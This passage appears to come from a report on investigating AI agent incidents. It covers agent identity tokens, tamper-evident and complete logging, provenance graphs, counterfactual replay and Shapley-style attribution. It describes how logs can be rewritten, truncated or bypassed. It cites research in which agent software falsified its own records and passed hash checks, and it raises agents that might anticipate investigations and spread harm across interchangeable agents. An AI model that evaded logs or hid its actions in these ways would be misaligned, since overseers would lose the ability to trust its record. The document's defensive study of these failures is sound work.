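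A company can adopt RFC 8693 and still lose the agent's identity, because the `actor_token` is optional. If the software submits only Ana's token, delegation is impossible and the agent impersonates her. Even if the software submits both tokens, the authorization server's settings determine whether the new token names both Ana and the agent.

The `sub` field also shows whose authority the agent used, but not necessarily whose instruction it followed. Ana let the agent edit contact details, but she may never have asked it to enter this address. For sensitive actions, the authorization server can send an approval request to her phone and log her response. Kasselman and colleagues warn that clicking "yes" in the agent's own window does not count as authorization unless the server turns that click into a verifiable grant.

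### Long chains and old software

RFC 8693 can represent a handover by placing one `act` field inside another. If the intake agent passed Ana's request to the search agent, which passed it to the records agent, the final token could contain:

```
"sub": "ana",
"act": { "sub": "records-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "search-agent",
                  "act": { "sub": "intake-agent" } } }
```

The actors are nested, with the current one on the outside and the earliest in the middle. Jones and colleagues class earlier actors as "informational only", and the database must ignore them when it decides whether to allow an action. A mistake in the record of earlier actors would therefore not block any action, and could go unnoticed until an investigator relied on it.

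The standard also has no common rules for extending and preserving the chain. Prasad and colleagues propose an identifier that the server creates at the start of a job and keeps through every exchange. In the stronger versions, each agent also signs a proof of its step, though this helps an investigator only if somebody keeps the proofs. To protect privacy, some versions show the receiving system only the current actor, so the database's own history would still omit the intake and search agents. The proposal has no rules for merging branches, which are needed when an agent divides a job among five helpers and combines their answers.

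Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are even harder to trace. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, observes that existing methods assume a single trust domain and few handovers. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that the main token formats have no consistent way to represent delegated actors or classify their type. An investigator might therefore find a name in the `act` field and not know whether it belongs to an AI agent or an ordinary program. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) urge governments, standards bodies and companies to agree on common agent identifiers before incompatible commercial ones become entrenched. There is already wide interest in the problem, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts over 600 formal responses to the concept paper by Booth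 and colleagues.

Some older software can't read these tokens and accepts only an ordinary account and password. Kasselman and colleagues allow for this by letting an agent exchange its main credential for a secondary one that the old system accepts. If Ana's database had this limitation, the company could put a gateway in front of it. This program would check each delegation token, log both names and then sign in as svc-support. The database history would still show only svc-support, but the investigator could match its entries to the gateway's log. This works only if every request passes through the gateway and only the gateway has the password.

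Engineering time is another obstacle. Copying an existing key takes a few minutes, but in Baron's survey, 23% of respondents estimated that authentication for a typical agent took one to three days of work, and 20% estimated four to ten days.

### Theft, hijacking and motive

CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* explains that an attacker who steals a workload's key can impersonate that workload until the key expires. If the stolen key were the agent's, the database would record `support-agent` for a change the agent never made. This could mislead an investigator more than the shared account `svc-support` did, because everyone knew that several programs used that account. Some systems reduce the risk by requiring the software to sign each request with its private key, so that a copied token is useless on its own. But a thief who controls the machine that holds the key can still sign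 requests. The investigator therefore needs a second record, such as a reliable tool-call log, to confirm that the agent made the call.

When an agent is hijacked, its credential is still genuine. The database correctly names Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor, even though an outsider's planted message prompted the change. *Authorization Architectures* distinguishes the authority path, which runs from person to agent to tool, from the information path, which runs from sources such as messages and documents to the final action. A delegation record covers only the authority path, so the company has to record the information path separately to capture the planted message.

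Even if an identity system ruled out a stolen key, the other three explanations for the 14:02 entry would remain possible, and the probability of a misaligned agent would barely change.

Separate identities make it easier to look for a motive in the agent's past behaviour. The investigator can list every email address that `support-agent` changed in the past year, check which changes were wrong, and see whether the wrong changes mostly affected customers who complained. Under the shared `svc-support` account, the list would have mixed changes made by three agents.

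## Records an agent cannot edit or leave gaps in

A list of every email address that `support-agent` changed in the past year is only as reliable as the log it comes from, and the software that runs the agent usually writes that log. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *HANSARD*, summing it up as "the record is produced by the suspects". They design for three adversaries: an outsider who hijacks agents through the material they read, an agent that expects an investigation and prepares for it, and someone who controls part of the logging system.

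A log has integrity if nobody has changed an entry, and completeness if no entry is missing. Either failure can lead an investigator to the wrong explanation. If someone edited the tool-call entry from 14:02 to show Mr Okafor's correct address, the investigator would blame a bug in the update tool. If the entry were missing, the investigator would suspect a stolen key, because the database would show a change that the agent apparently never made.

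### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash under a modern function. In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

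*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i*−1), entry *i*)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*(*i*) is the hash stored with entry *i*. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. A chained log of Ana's request might look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters:

```
1  14:01:50  request from ana                         3f9a
2  14:01:58  call: read latest message, cust. 4471    c07e
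3  14:02:01  result: text of the message              81d2
4  14:02:07  call: set email, cust. 4471, address     5b46
5  14:02:10  reply to ana: record updated             e913
```

Suppose someone changes the address in entry 4. An investigator who recomputes the hash from the previous hash, 81d2, and the altered entry gets, say, 7c10, which doesn't match the stored 5b46, so the chain breaks at entry 4. The person could store 7c10 instead, but the hash of entry 5 would then be wrong, because the software computed it from 5b46. If they recomputed that hash too, the altered log would pass every check, and the edit could be detected only if somebody else still had a copy of entry 5's original hash, e913. The current release of *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, has this weakness, because anyone with administrative control can rewrite the log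 from a chosen point and recompute the rest.

Digital signatures make such a rewrite harder, because the forger also needs the private key that signed the entries. Nian and colleagues rank protection from none, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures. But if the agent's software holds the signing key, it can put a valid signature on a false entry.

These methods are much older than AI agents. In 1998 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described how to protect logs on a machine that an intruder might take over. Their method can protect entries written before the takeover, but nobody can trust later ones. Certificate Transparency later applied related methods to the certificates that identify websites, recording them in public append-only logs that outsiders can check.

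### Why somebody else needs the latest hash

If someone deletes entries 4 and 5 from Ana's log, the remaining three still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* points out that a log with its last entries removed looks exactly like one that never had them. The investigator would see that the agent read Mr Okafor's message and then apparently did nothing.

The remedy is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the log's keeper can't change them. If the company's outside auditor has recorded "5 entries, latest hash e913", the three-entry version won't match. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do and keeps its log on a separate machine, supplies the latest hash on request so operators can store it in an outside append-only archive.

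Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer of protection adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry, which has no later entry to reveal the change. Grouping entries into batches of 100 and sealing each batch under a single hash exposed changes there too. The hardest case was a forked log, in which the keeper shows different versions of events to different people. Each version is valid on its own, so the researchers could detect the fork only after they had published the batch hashes on a public blockchain, and then they detected it every time. Because they used artificial workloads and known types of attack, their perfect scores show that the mechanism works as designed but give little evidence of how it would fare against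 an inventive attacker.

Recording an event took little time or storage, about 48 microseconds at the median and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage, without a blockchain, sufficient for settling a company's internal questions. They recommend public anchoring for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral record keeper.

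Somebody who took over the machine could still rewrite entries that the company hasn't yet published. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, that is up to 100 seconds of history. Publishing more often shortens that window but costs more.

### Events that nobody recorded

Suppose the support agent made another database call at 14:02:04 and its software never logged it. The software then computed the hash of entry 4 from entry 3 as usual, so every check still passes, including the comparison with the auditor's copy of the latest hash.

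Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no check of the log alone can safely establish that an agent broke no rules. The log can be the same whether the agent did only what was recorded or also did something forbidden that nobody recorded, so any check that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the latest hash don't change this, because they cover only the entries that someone submitted.

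Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the problem in working software. They added a hash chain to a coding agent's record and made the agent's software falsify the record as it ran. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and a model from another company also found none.

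Records can have gaps without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a popular coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, or an invalid one, the software refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs on one model. Because the refused calls never ran, an investigator would lose little information about the damage, but would lose direct evidence of the model's intent.

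### Sequence numbers on each channel

A missing event becomes visible if something other than the agent's software numbers events as they happen. Suppose every call to the customer database has to pass through a gateway, which gives each call the next number before forwarding it:

```
tool calls
207  14:01:58  read latest message, customer 4471
209  14:02:07  set email, customer 4471
```

If the call numbers in a log jump from 207 to 209, an investigator can tell that one call is missing and roughly when it happened, but not what it did. If tool calls, messages between agents and other channels each have their own counter, the investigator can also tell what kind of event is missing.

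The gateway has to assign the number when the call passes. If the agent's software numbered entries as it wrote them, the unrecorded call would never get a number, and the log would go from 207 to 208 with no gap. If the last call is missing from the log, no gap appears until another call follows, so the latest number needs an outside copy, as the latest hash does.

A gap may still have an innocent cause. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records are lost when several programs write to one log at once. Without any attacker, 9.66% of records vanished silently with two writers and 31.32% with eight. At those rates, a gap is weak evidence, even if we assume that a misaligned agent always leaves one at the critical moment. By the earlier calculation, a gap would raise a 1% prior to about 9% if ordinary errors lose 10% of records, and to only about 3% if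 they lose 31%. If the log normally loses one record in a thousand, the same gap would raise the probability to about 91%. A company that wants gaps to count as evidence therefore has to make its logging reliable first, for instance by passing all entries through a single writer, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do.

### HANSARD's capture points

HANSARD combines these methods and places them at five capture points. A capture point is a place outside the agent's reach where a separate program records the agent's actions as they pass. If Ana's company divided her request among an intake agent, a search agent and a records agent, the five points would capture:

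| Capture point | What it would record for Ana's request |
|---|---|
| Model call | The full prompt, including Mr Okafor's message, and the model's output |
| Tool call | The instruction to set the email field, with the new address |
| Message between agents | The search agent's note telling the records agent which address to use |
| Memory write | Anything an agent saves for later jobs, such as a note that Mr Okafor has moved to a new address |
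| Delegation | The intake agent's handover of Ana's request to the search agent |

Memory writes are easy to overlook. If the agent saved a wrong address in its memory in May and used it in June, the June records would show that the address came from memory but not how it got into memory.

The recording programs are not AI agents, so instructions hidden in the text they record can't influence them. Each keeps its signing key in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields its contents from other software. Each numbers the entries in its own channel, chains them together and continuously publishes hashes to an outside log. The capture points label every piece of text in a prompt with its source, and the agent can't change the labels. An investigator could therefore tell whether the address came from Ana, from Mr Okafor's message or from the agent's memory, which a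 delegation token can't show. Sardianos and colleagues store the agent's own explanation of its reasoning, but don't accept it as evidence of a cause when they later reconstruct the incident.

Before the agent starts work, the company seals and publishes a readiness profile, a signed statement of which channels it records, which ones it knows it doesn't record, how long it will keep the evidence and what will trigger an alarm. Ana's employer might state that it records every tool call but not the changes that administrators make directly in the database. An investigator who later found no record of an administrator's edit would know that the company had never promised to keep one, but would also know that any missing record of a tool call ought to exist. Without a profile, the company could claim afterwards that it had never collected evidence that would embarrass it.

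The sequence numbers also let the system raise an alarm as soon as a call is missing, such as when call 209 arrives after 207. If the profile provides for it, the system can then hold the next action until a person approves it. With this alarm, somebody would have looked into the missing call in Mr Okafor's record within minutes. In the original story, the investigation starts three weeks later, when temporary files and employees' memories may be gone.

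Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD "an architecture, not a system" and report no experiments, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise or whether a company could afford it at the volume of a real support department. Its most contestable claim is that an agent cannot act without passing through the five points. A single tool call can start a program that makes hundreds of changes, but the capture point would record only the one call. The claim is more plausible for a support agent with two narrowly defined tools than for a coding agent that can run any command.

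### Signed messages in Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) takes a different approach to missing records in groups of language-model agents, robots and human supervisors. Du and Chen have built and tested their system in simulation. The sender signs each message, cites the earlier messages it acts on and states the message's intended effect. The recipient signs a receipt. A recorder then seals all messages from a fixed period under a single hash.

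Citations let an investigator identify a missing message as well as detect that it is missing. If the records agent's instruction cites a message from the search agent that nobody can find, the citation shows which message is missing. In the earlier example with Ana and her colleague Ben, citations would also connect the database change to one of their two requests. However, the agents write the citations themselves, so a misaligned agent could cite a message that had nothing to do with its decision, and the signature would prove only which agent wrote the citation.

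Du and Chen tested forged and deleted messages on a signed record and on an unsigned copy of it. On the unsigned copy, the forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts. On the signed record, the forgeries failed verification and the findings stayed the same. In 450 deletion tests, the system flagged every deletion and identified the author of the missing message. Storage came to 393 bytes per message and 118 kilobytes per incident. These results are good for a prototype, but they depend on the assumptions that nobody steals a signing key and that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.

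### A second record to compare with the first

Dai and colleagues leave the agent's own record alone and keep a second one, a ledger, outside it. The ledger logs everything that passes between the agent's software and the model, every process the software starts and every file it changes. They then compare the two to find events omitted from the agent's record and entries in it that have no match in the ledger, which are fabrications or rewrites.

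The strictest test used 84 new runs, with the rules of comparison fixed beforehand. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. Careful reading was less reliable. In an earlier set of 115 altered records, the best AI examiner spotted 49% and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals, while a panel of people spotted 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to a support agent that works all day.

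Another experiment shows why the ledger has to cover actions as well as conversations. The researchers made the agent's software tell the model that a failed test had passed, and write the same falsehood in its record. Both accounts of the conversation therefore agreed but were wrong. The process log still held the test's real exit code, which exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

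Ana's company already has a second record of its agent's tool calls in the database history. A nightly program could match every change under `support-agent` to a tool call, and every successful call to a change. An unmatched change would suggest a stolen key or a gap in the agent's log, while an unmatched call would suggest a fault in the tool or a false entry. The program would be fairly easy to write, and it would have flagged an unexplained change the next morning.

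Zhao works through a similar case, invented for teaching. An agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its usual path, or the log may have lost the entry. People could also send mail from that account, so Zhao classes the sender as undecidable.

### Draft standards for audit logs

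*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for audit records that any agent could use. The draft is one person's submission to the IETF, which has not adopted it. Each record identifies the agent, the type of action and its outcome, and states whether the recorder wrote it before or after the action. It also contains the hash of the previous record. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record before any change to outside data and another after it, so a crash halfway through would still leave a trace of the attempt.

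The draft lets agents write their own records at the two lowest of its five trust levels, and recommends an independent recorder at the higher ones. The last record of a session contains a count and an overall hash, which Sharif advises companies to store elsewhere. This step is optional, but it is important because the chain covers only one session. Deleting an entire session would not break the chain, and only an outside list of sessions would expose the loss. AGTP-LOG, another draft submitted to the IETF, is stricter about independence because the platform that runs the log signs every statement and the agent never has the key.

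Many companies will start from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about how software runs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still have "Development" status, give standard names to events such as creating an agent, invoking it and running a tool, and to details such as the agent's version and the conversation's identifier. Software records the standing instructions and chat history only if the company opts in, so a default installation could log that the agent ran at 14:02 without keeping Mr Okafor's message. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that monitoring tools of this kind rely on the operator to cooperate and let the operator edit the log. Such logs are useful for finding faults, but they are weak evidence when somebody has a reason to lie.

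The IETF working group's version of the identity draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao notes that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action and omit details such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet that minimum without showing the new address on Mr Okafor's record.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically, but a 2026 amendment postponed this requirement to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Sharif's August draft still gives the old date. Whether the Act treats an agent as high-risk depends on how the agent is used. The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute or who should write them.

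### Unrecorded channels and dishonest log keepers

None of these designs can record an event that avoids every capture point. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the recorded channel, the system missed responsibility amounting to 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it never blamed anyone too heavily as a result. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because a recorder can protect only what reaches it.

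A company can reduce this problem by closing the other routes. Dai and colleagues confined their strictest runs to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Ana's employer could similarly give the database password only to the gateway. A service that uses trusted hardware to check the gateway's code could also show outsiders that nobody had modified the code, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave that to future work.

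A dishonest log keeper is harder to deal with, because the keeper may control the gateway, its counter and its key. Publishing hashes prevents later changes but doesn't stop the keeper from writing a false entry. Sardianos and colleagues accept that one organisation can't solve this alone, and rely on other organisations' records to expose the inconsistency.

The company that hosts the model is an obvious candidate to keep such a record. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from their strictest test, and every copy matched their own ledger exactly. An administrator at Ana's company who altered the prompt log could not alter the provider's copy. But that copy would not show what happened in the database, and a provider whose model is under suspicion has an interest in the outcome.

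### Storage, delay and employees' privacy

The delay from recording actions seems manageable. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action and recording it before it ran. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, about 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds, when the recorder sealed a batch and prepared its hash for publication. Few employees would notice either delay, since a language model often takes seconds to respond.

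Storage needs depend mainly on how much text the company keeps. If Ana's agent produced 20,000 events a day at 512 bytes each, a year of events would fill less than 4 gigabytes. Full prompts and documents would take far more, and a second record adds to the total. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in practice. This was because two of the products rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

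Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete record of the support agent's work would contain every request Ana types, the time she types it and every customer message the agent reads. Her manager could use it to measure how fast she works or to read what she writes about colleagues. Bindschaedler and colleagues limit access by encrypting each event under its own key, so the company can decrypt, say, three events out of a thousand for an investigator without exposing the rest. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it.

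Sharif stores only a hash of the text. An investigator could then test whether the agent's instruction contained a particular address, but couldn't recover an address that nobody had thought to test. The hash also protects the addresses less than it appears to, because anyone with a list of customers' addresses and the rest of the instruction can hash the instruction with each address in turn and look for a match.

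With *aiAuthZ*, a company can erase the encrypted text after a set period and keep the hashes, so the chain can still be verified. How long the company kept the text would determine how much the investigator could learn about Mr Okafor's record. If the company erased the text after two weeks, an investigator who arrived in the third week could confirm that the agent made two calls and that nobody had edited the log. But the company would have erased the message that the agent read between those calls, which was the best evidence of whether an outsider had planted an instruction there.

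## Finding which agent or input caused the harm

Even a complete and trustworthy record of Ana's request is only a list of events in time order. To find a cause, an investigator traces the 14:02 change back to everything that could have influenced it, then tests which of those things made a difference.

### Tracing an action back to its origin

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, tried the tracing step on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps. It can send emails, run commands and schedule jobs for itself. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks and saved a copy of the disk after each one. They then compared consecutive copies to see which files each task had changed.

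The most informative files were the session transcripts, which hold the user's messages, the model's visible reasoning and every tool call with its arguments. Each tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it. Gruber and Hilgert also recovered the assistant's memory notes, old copies of its settings and the history of its scheduled jobs. They could read deleted conversations too, because OpenClaw renames a deleted transcript and leaves it on the disk.

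An investigator traces an action to its origin by reading backwards from the tool call to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning. Some entries can name the wrong source. When OpenClaw hands part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the task as a message from the user, although the main agent wrote it. An investigator who opened only that file would blame a person for the agent's instruction. The main agent's transcript contains the call that started the helper, so the investigator has to read both files together.

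Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started on its own, and those with too little evidence to classify. The 14:02 change is hard to classify because Ana asked for an edit but not for this address.

The exact text the model had read before each decision could not be recovered, because OpenClaw assembles that text afresh each time and doesn't store it, and the memory and settings files that went into it may have changed since. The record of the model's reasoning was also incomplete, because several model providers release only a summary and encrypt the rest. A tool call that appears in OpenClaw's detailed runtime logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody tampered with the transcript. OpenClaw deletes those logs after 24 hours, so an investigator who arrived three weeks later could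 not make that comparison.

Repeating a task didn't always leave the same traces either. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a list of periodic tasks. An investigator who finds no scheduled job therefore can't conclude that the user never asked for a reminder. The study covered only disk evidence from one product on one operating system, so other assistants may leave more or less evidence.

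### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph shows where each thing in a run came from. Its nodes are people, agents, messages, memory entries and tool calls, and its arrows show how one affected another. If an intake agent, a search agent and a records agent shared Ana's request, part of the graph might look like this:

```
ana               -- delegated to -->    intake agent
intake agent      -- delegated to -->    search agent
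customer message  -- in context of -->   search agent
memory note       -- in context of -->   search agent
search agent      -- sent -->            wrong address
wrong address     -- in context of -->   records agent
records agent     -- called -->          set email, customer 4471
```

The investigator starts at the bottom and follows the arrows upwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on such records, distinguishes influence from support. A false memory note, for example, can cause an action without justifying it. The investigator therefore needs the arrows that show influence, rather than those that show support, which are used to check whether an agent's answer is well founded.

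The "in context of" arrows are the hard ones to determine. In an ordinary program, an investigator can follow a value from one variable to the next, but a language model computes its output from the whole prompt, so any text in the prompt may have affected any call. If the search agent's prompt held 40 pieces of text and the agent made 12 calls, the graph could have 480 arrows, most of them irrelevant.

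Looking for matching words rules out some candidates but misses many connections. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that a text can lead to an action. The agent may copy or paraphrase it, as when an address in a message ends up in the database. The text may change the agent's decision without any of its words appearing in the tool call. Or the agent may save it to memory and use it days later in a different session. The paper's auditing tool, NeuroTaint, compares meanings as well as words, follows texts through memory, and checks whether the call would still have happened without the suspect text. On 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real connections, and 92.1% of those it reported were real. Cai and colleagues wrote both the tool and the scenarios, so the tool may do less well elsewhere.

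Marking a text as untrusted doesn't rule it out as a cause. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took prompts for 450 tasks, added statements that pointed to a wrong action, and varied only the label on each statement's source. The statements lowered the models' support for the right action by 2.08 on a logarithmic scale when labelled trusted, and by 1.10 when labelled untrusted. In a separate test, the researchers removed one piece of valid evidence from each prompt. In 2.4% of comparisons, this turned a right answer into a wrong one, and also removing the unauthorised text made it right again. The tests were artificial and the models much weaker than the best current ones, so these figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in a company.

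Sardianos and colleagues deal with the excess arrows by grouping text by source and ranking the groups. They rank by shared words and similar meaning, then by the model's internal activity if they have access to it. These rankings only help the investigator decide what to test first. An arrow counts as evidence of a cause only after someone has removed the text and run the agent again.

### Running the episode again with something removed

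Counterfactual replay means re-running a recorded episode with one agent, input or event removed, to see whether the harm still occurs. For Ana's request, the investigator would:

1. Load the same model version, settings and random seeds, along with the recorded result of every tool call. Sardianos and colleagues call this package a determinism capsule.
2. Disconnect the real database, so that the replay can't edit Mr Okafor's record again, and answer the agents' calls from the recording.
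3. Run the episode unchanged many times and count how often the wrong address goes in.
4. Remove one item, so that the agents see nothing in its place, and count again.

The effect of the removed item *X* is the difference between the two rates:

*v*(*X*) = *P*(harm) − *P*(harm when *X* is removed)

With invented results for 100 runs of each version:

| Removed | Runs with the wrong address | Effect |
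|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 | |
| The customer's message | 4 | 0.93 |
| The memory note | 95 | 0.02 |
| Ana's request | 0 | 0.97 |

The message made a large difference. The memory note may have made none, because a gap of two runs in 100 could easily be due to chance. Sardianos and colleagues count something as a cause only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its effect is above a threshold, which the investigator has to state with the finding. Ana's request has the largest effect, since nobody would have edited the record without it, but she did nothing wrong. The test also can't show whether the message contained a planted instruction or the agent misread an innocent one.

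A recording contains responses only to the calls that the agents made in the original run. If the search agent is rerun without the message and looks up an older message that it didn't open the first time, the replay software has no stored response to return. The investigator must then either stop the run or make up a plausible response, which weakens the result.

The replay's starting point also matters. Suppose that in May the agent saved a wrong address to another customer database and a note about it in memory. If the investigator replays the June job with only the note removed, the agent may still find the wrong address in the database. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that such a replay measures only the effect of what the agent was shown. To measure the full effect of the May error, the investigator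 has to start the replay before the error or correct the database as well as removing the note.

### Finding the step that settled the outcome

Replay can also pick out a step within one agent's run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but it only carries out the agent's earlier decision.

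Shah's software, CAR, tests a step by having the same model choose it again, rather than by deleting it. CAR keeps everything before the step as recorded, lets the agent carry on from the new choice, and repeats this many times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the original step mattered.

Repeating an early step also makes the agent repeat every later one, which can make the early step look more important than it was. Suppose that 30% of runs end in a refund if the agent repeats the lookup, 30% if it repeats the decision, and 100% if it repeats only the call that issues the refund. The lookup seems as important as the decision, but repeating it changed the outcome only by giving the agent another chance to decide. CAR therefore selects the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, in this case the decision. Shah calls this step the point of commitment. CAR can also force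 a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap in a different model. Swapping models would let Ana's company check whether another model would have made the same mistake.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a slightly different test. A language model proposes corrections to a step, the software re-runs everything after it, and the step counts as responsible if any correction leads to success. This suits an engineer who wants a repair better than it suits an investigator, since a step can be labelled responsible merely because a better choice there would have rescued the run.

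### When another agent would have done the same

Suppose the company runs two search agents, A and B, so that one can take over if the other fails. Both read the same thread of messages and send the wrong address, and an ordinary program writes whichever arrives first to the database. If the investigator removes either agent, the other's wrong address still goes in. Each agent therefore has a measured effect of zero, which wrongly suggests that neither contributed to the harm.

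Sardianos and colleagues use "attribution laundering" to mean spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single agent makes a difference. They consider it the characteristic way that investigations into groups of agents fail, and they expect an agent that anticipates an investigation to favour it. But the pattern doesn't prove that an agent meant to evade investigation, because companies deliberately create the same pattern when they duplicate agents for reliability.

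Du and Chen tested single-removal scoring, which CAR and *CausalFlow* use for individual steps, on simulated accidents in which either of two commands was enough to cause the harm. The method missed both commands every time. Shared causes were also common in their live tests, where groups of language-model agents worked on maths problems. In 138 of 145 failures, the agent that made the error shared responsibility with the agent that combined the answers. That figure is high partly because the researchers had given the combining agent a duty that, if carried out, would have prevented most of the failures.

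If B did nothing in the original run and would have stepped in only when A was missing, the investigator can hold B idle during the replay. Removing A then prevents the harm, so A was a cause. Sardianos and colleagues also report how many agents they had to hold, which here is one. An agent may be held only to what it actually did. If B sent the wrong address too, removing A while holding B to that action doesn't prevent the harm, so the investigator has to remove both together. Du and Chen would then give each a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the joint cause has two members. These degrees needn't add up to 1. If removing any one of three agents in a chain would have stopped the harm, each would get a degree of 1.

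### The synergy residual

Sardianos and colleagues propose a single number that reveals when a group caused harm that no member caused alone. They call it the synergy residual:

*ρ* = (*v*(all agents) − sum of *v*(each agent alone)) / *v*(all agents)

Here *v*(all agents) is the effect of removing every agent at once. In these three cases, removing them all always prevents the harm:

| Agents | Effect of removing each alone | Calculation | Residual |
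|---|---|---|---|
| Search agents A and B, interchangeable | 0, 0 | (1 − 0) / 1 | 1 |
| Intake, search and records agents in series, all necessary | 1, 1, 1 | (1 − 3) / 1 | −2 |
| Records agent, necessary, with interchangeable A and B | 1, 0, 0 | (1 − 1) / 1 | 0 |

A residual of 1 means the harm came from the combination, even though every individual effect was zero. The residual of −2 for the series means several agents could each have stopped the harm alone.

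In the third case, the investigator gets the same 0 as if the records agent had invented the address by itself, so the residual can't show that A and B were involved. This case differs from the first only in that a records agent has replaced the ordinary program that wrote to the database. A and B behaved identically in both, yet the residual fell from 1 to 0. An operator could therefore make the warning disappear by counting one more component as an agent. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves when some agents are redundant and others necessary, but most real systems probably have both kinds.

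### Dividing the effect between agents

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a group. To apply it to a harm, the investigator imagines removing the agents one at a time, assigns the harm to the agent whose removal stops it, and averages the results over every possible order of removal.

With only A and B, the second removal always stops the harm. Each agent comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. With the records agent included, there are six orders:

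```
order of removal       harm stops when this agent goes
records, A, B          records
records, B, A          records
A, records, B          records
B, records, A          records
A, B, records          B
B, A, records          A
```

The records agent gets 4/6, or 2/3, while A and B get 1/6 each. If the records agent had invented the address by itself, the shares would be 1, 0 and 0, so Shapley values distinguish the two incidents even though the residual is the same for both. The residual is the sum of the differences between each agent's Shapley share and its effect alone. With shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, those differences are −1/3 for the records agent and +1/6 for each search agent, so they cancel out.

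Shah tested CAR's Shapley estimator on an artificial run of three steps, in which the outcome was bad only if the first two both went wrong. It estimated the steps' shares of the effect as 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a total of 0.909. The correct total is 1 − *q*², where *q* is the chance that a step goes wrong when the agent chooses it again. Shah gives this total as 0.91, so *q* must be 0.3, and each of the first two steps should get 0.455, which is close to the estimates. CAR's single-step method would do much worse. Repeating the first step also repeats the second, which gives an effect of 0.91, while repeating only the second gives 0.70. These add up to 1.61, well above the correct total of 0.91.

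Shah reports only one other such test, a three-step run in which CAR correctly found the pivotal middle step. The two tests show that the arithmetic works when the causal structure is simple and known. CAR doesn't handle real tools with side effects, so its demonstrations used simulated ones.

A Shapley share is also an average over hypothetical situations, some very unlike the incident. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a study of recommender systems, compared these averages with a direct test of responsibility. When the question was why the system had included an item, the control with the highest Shapley score was actually responsible in at least 96% of incidents. Even so, *FunnelAudit* concludes that an average contribution can't certify responsibility for a particular incident.

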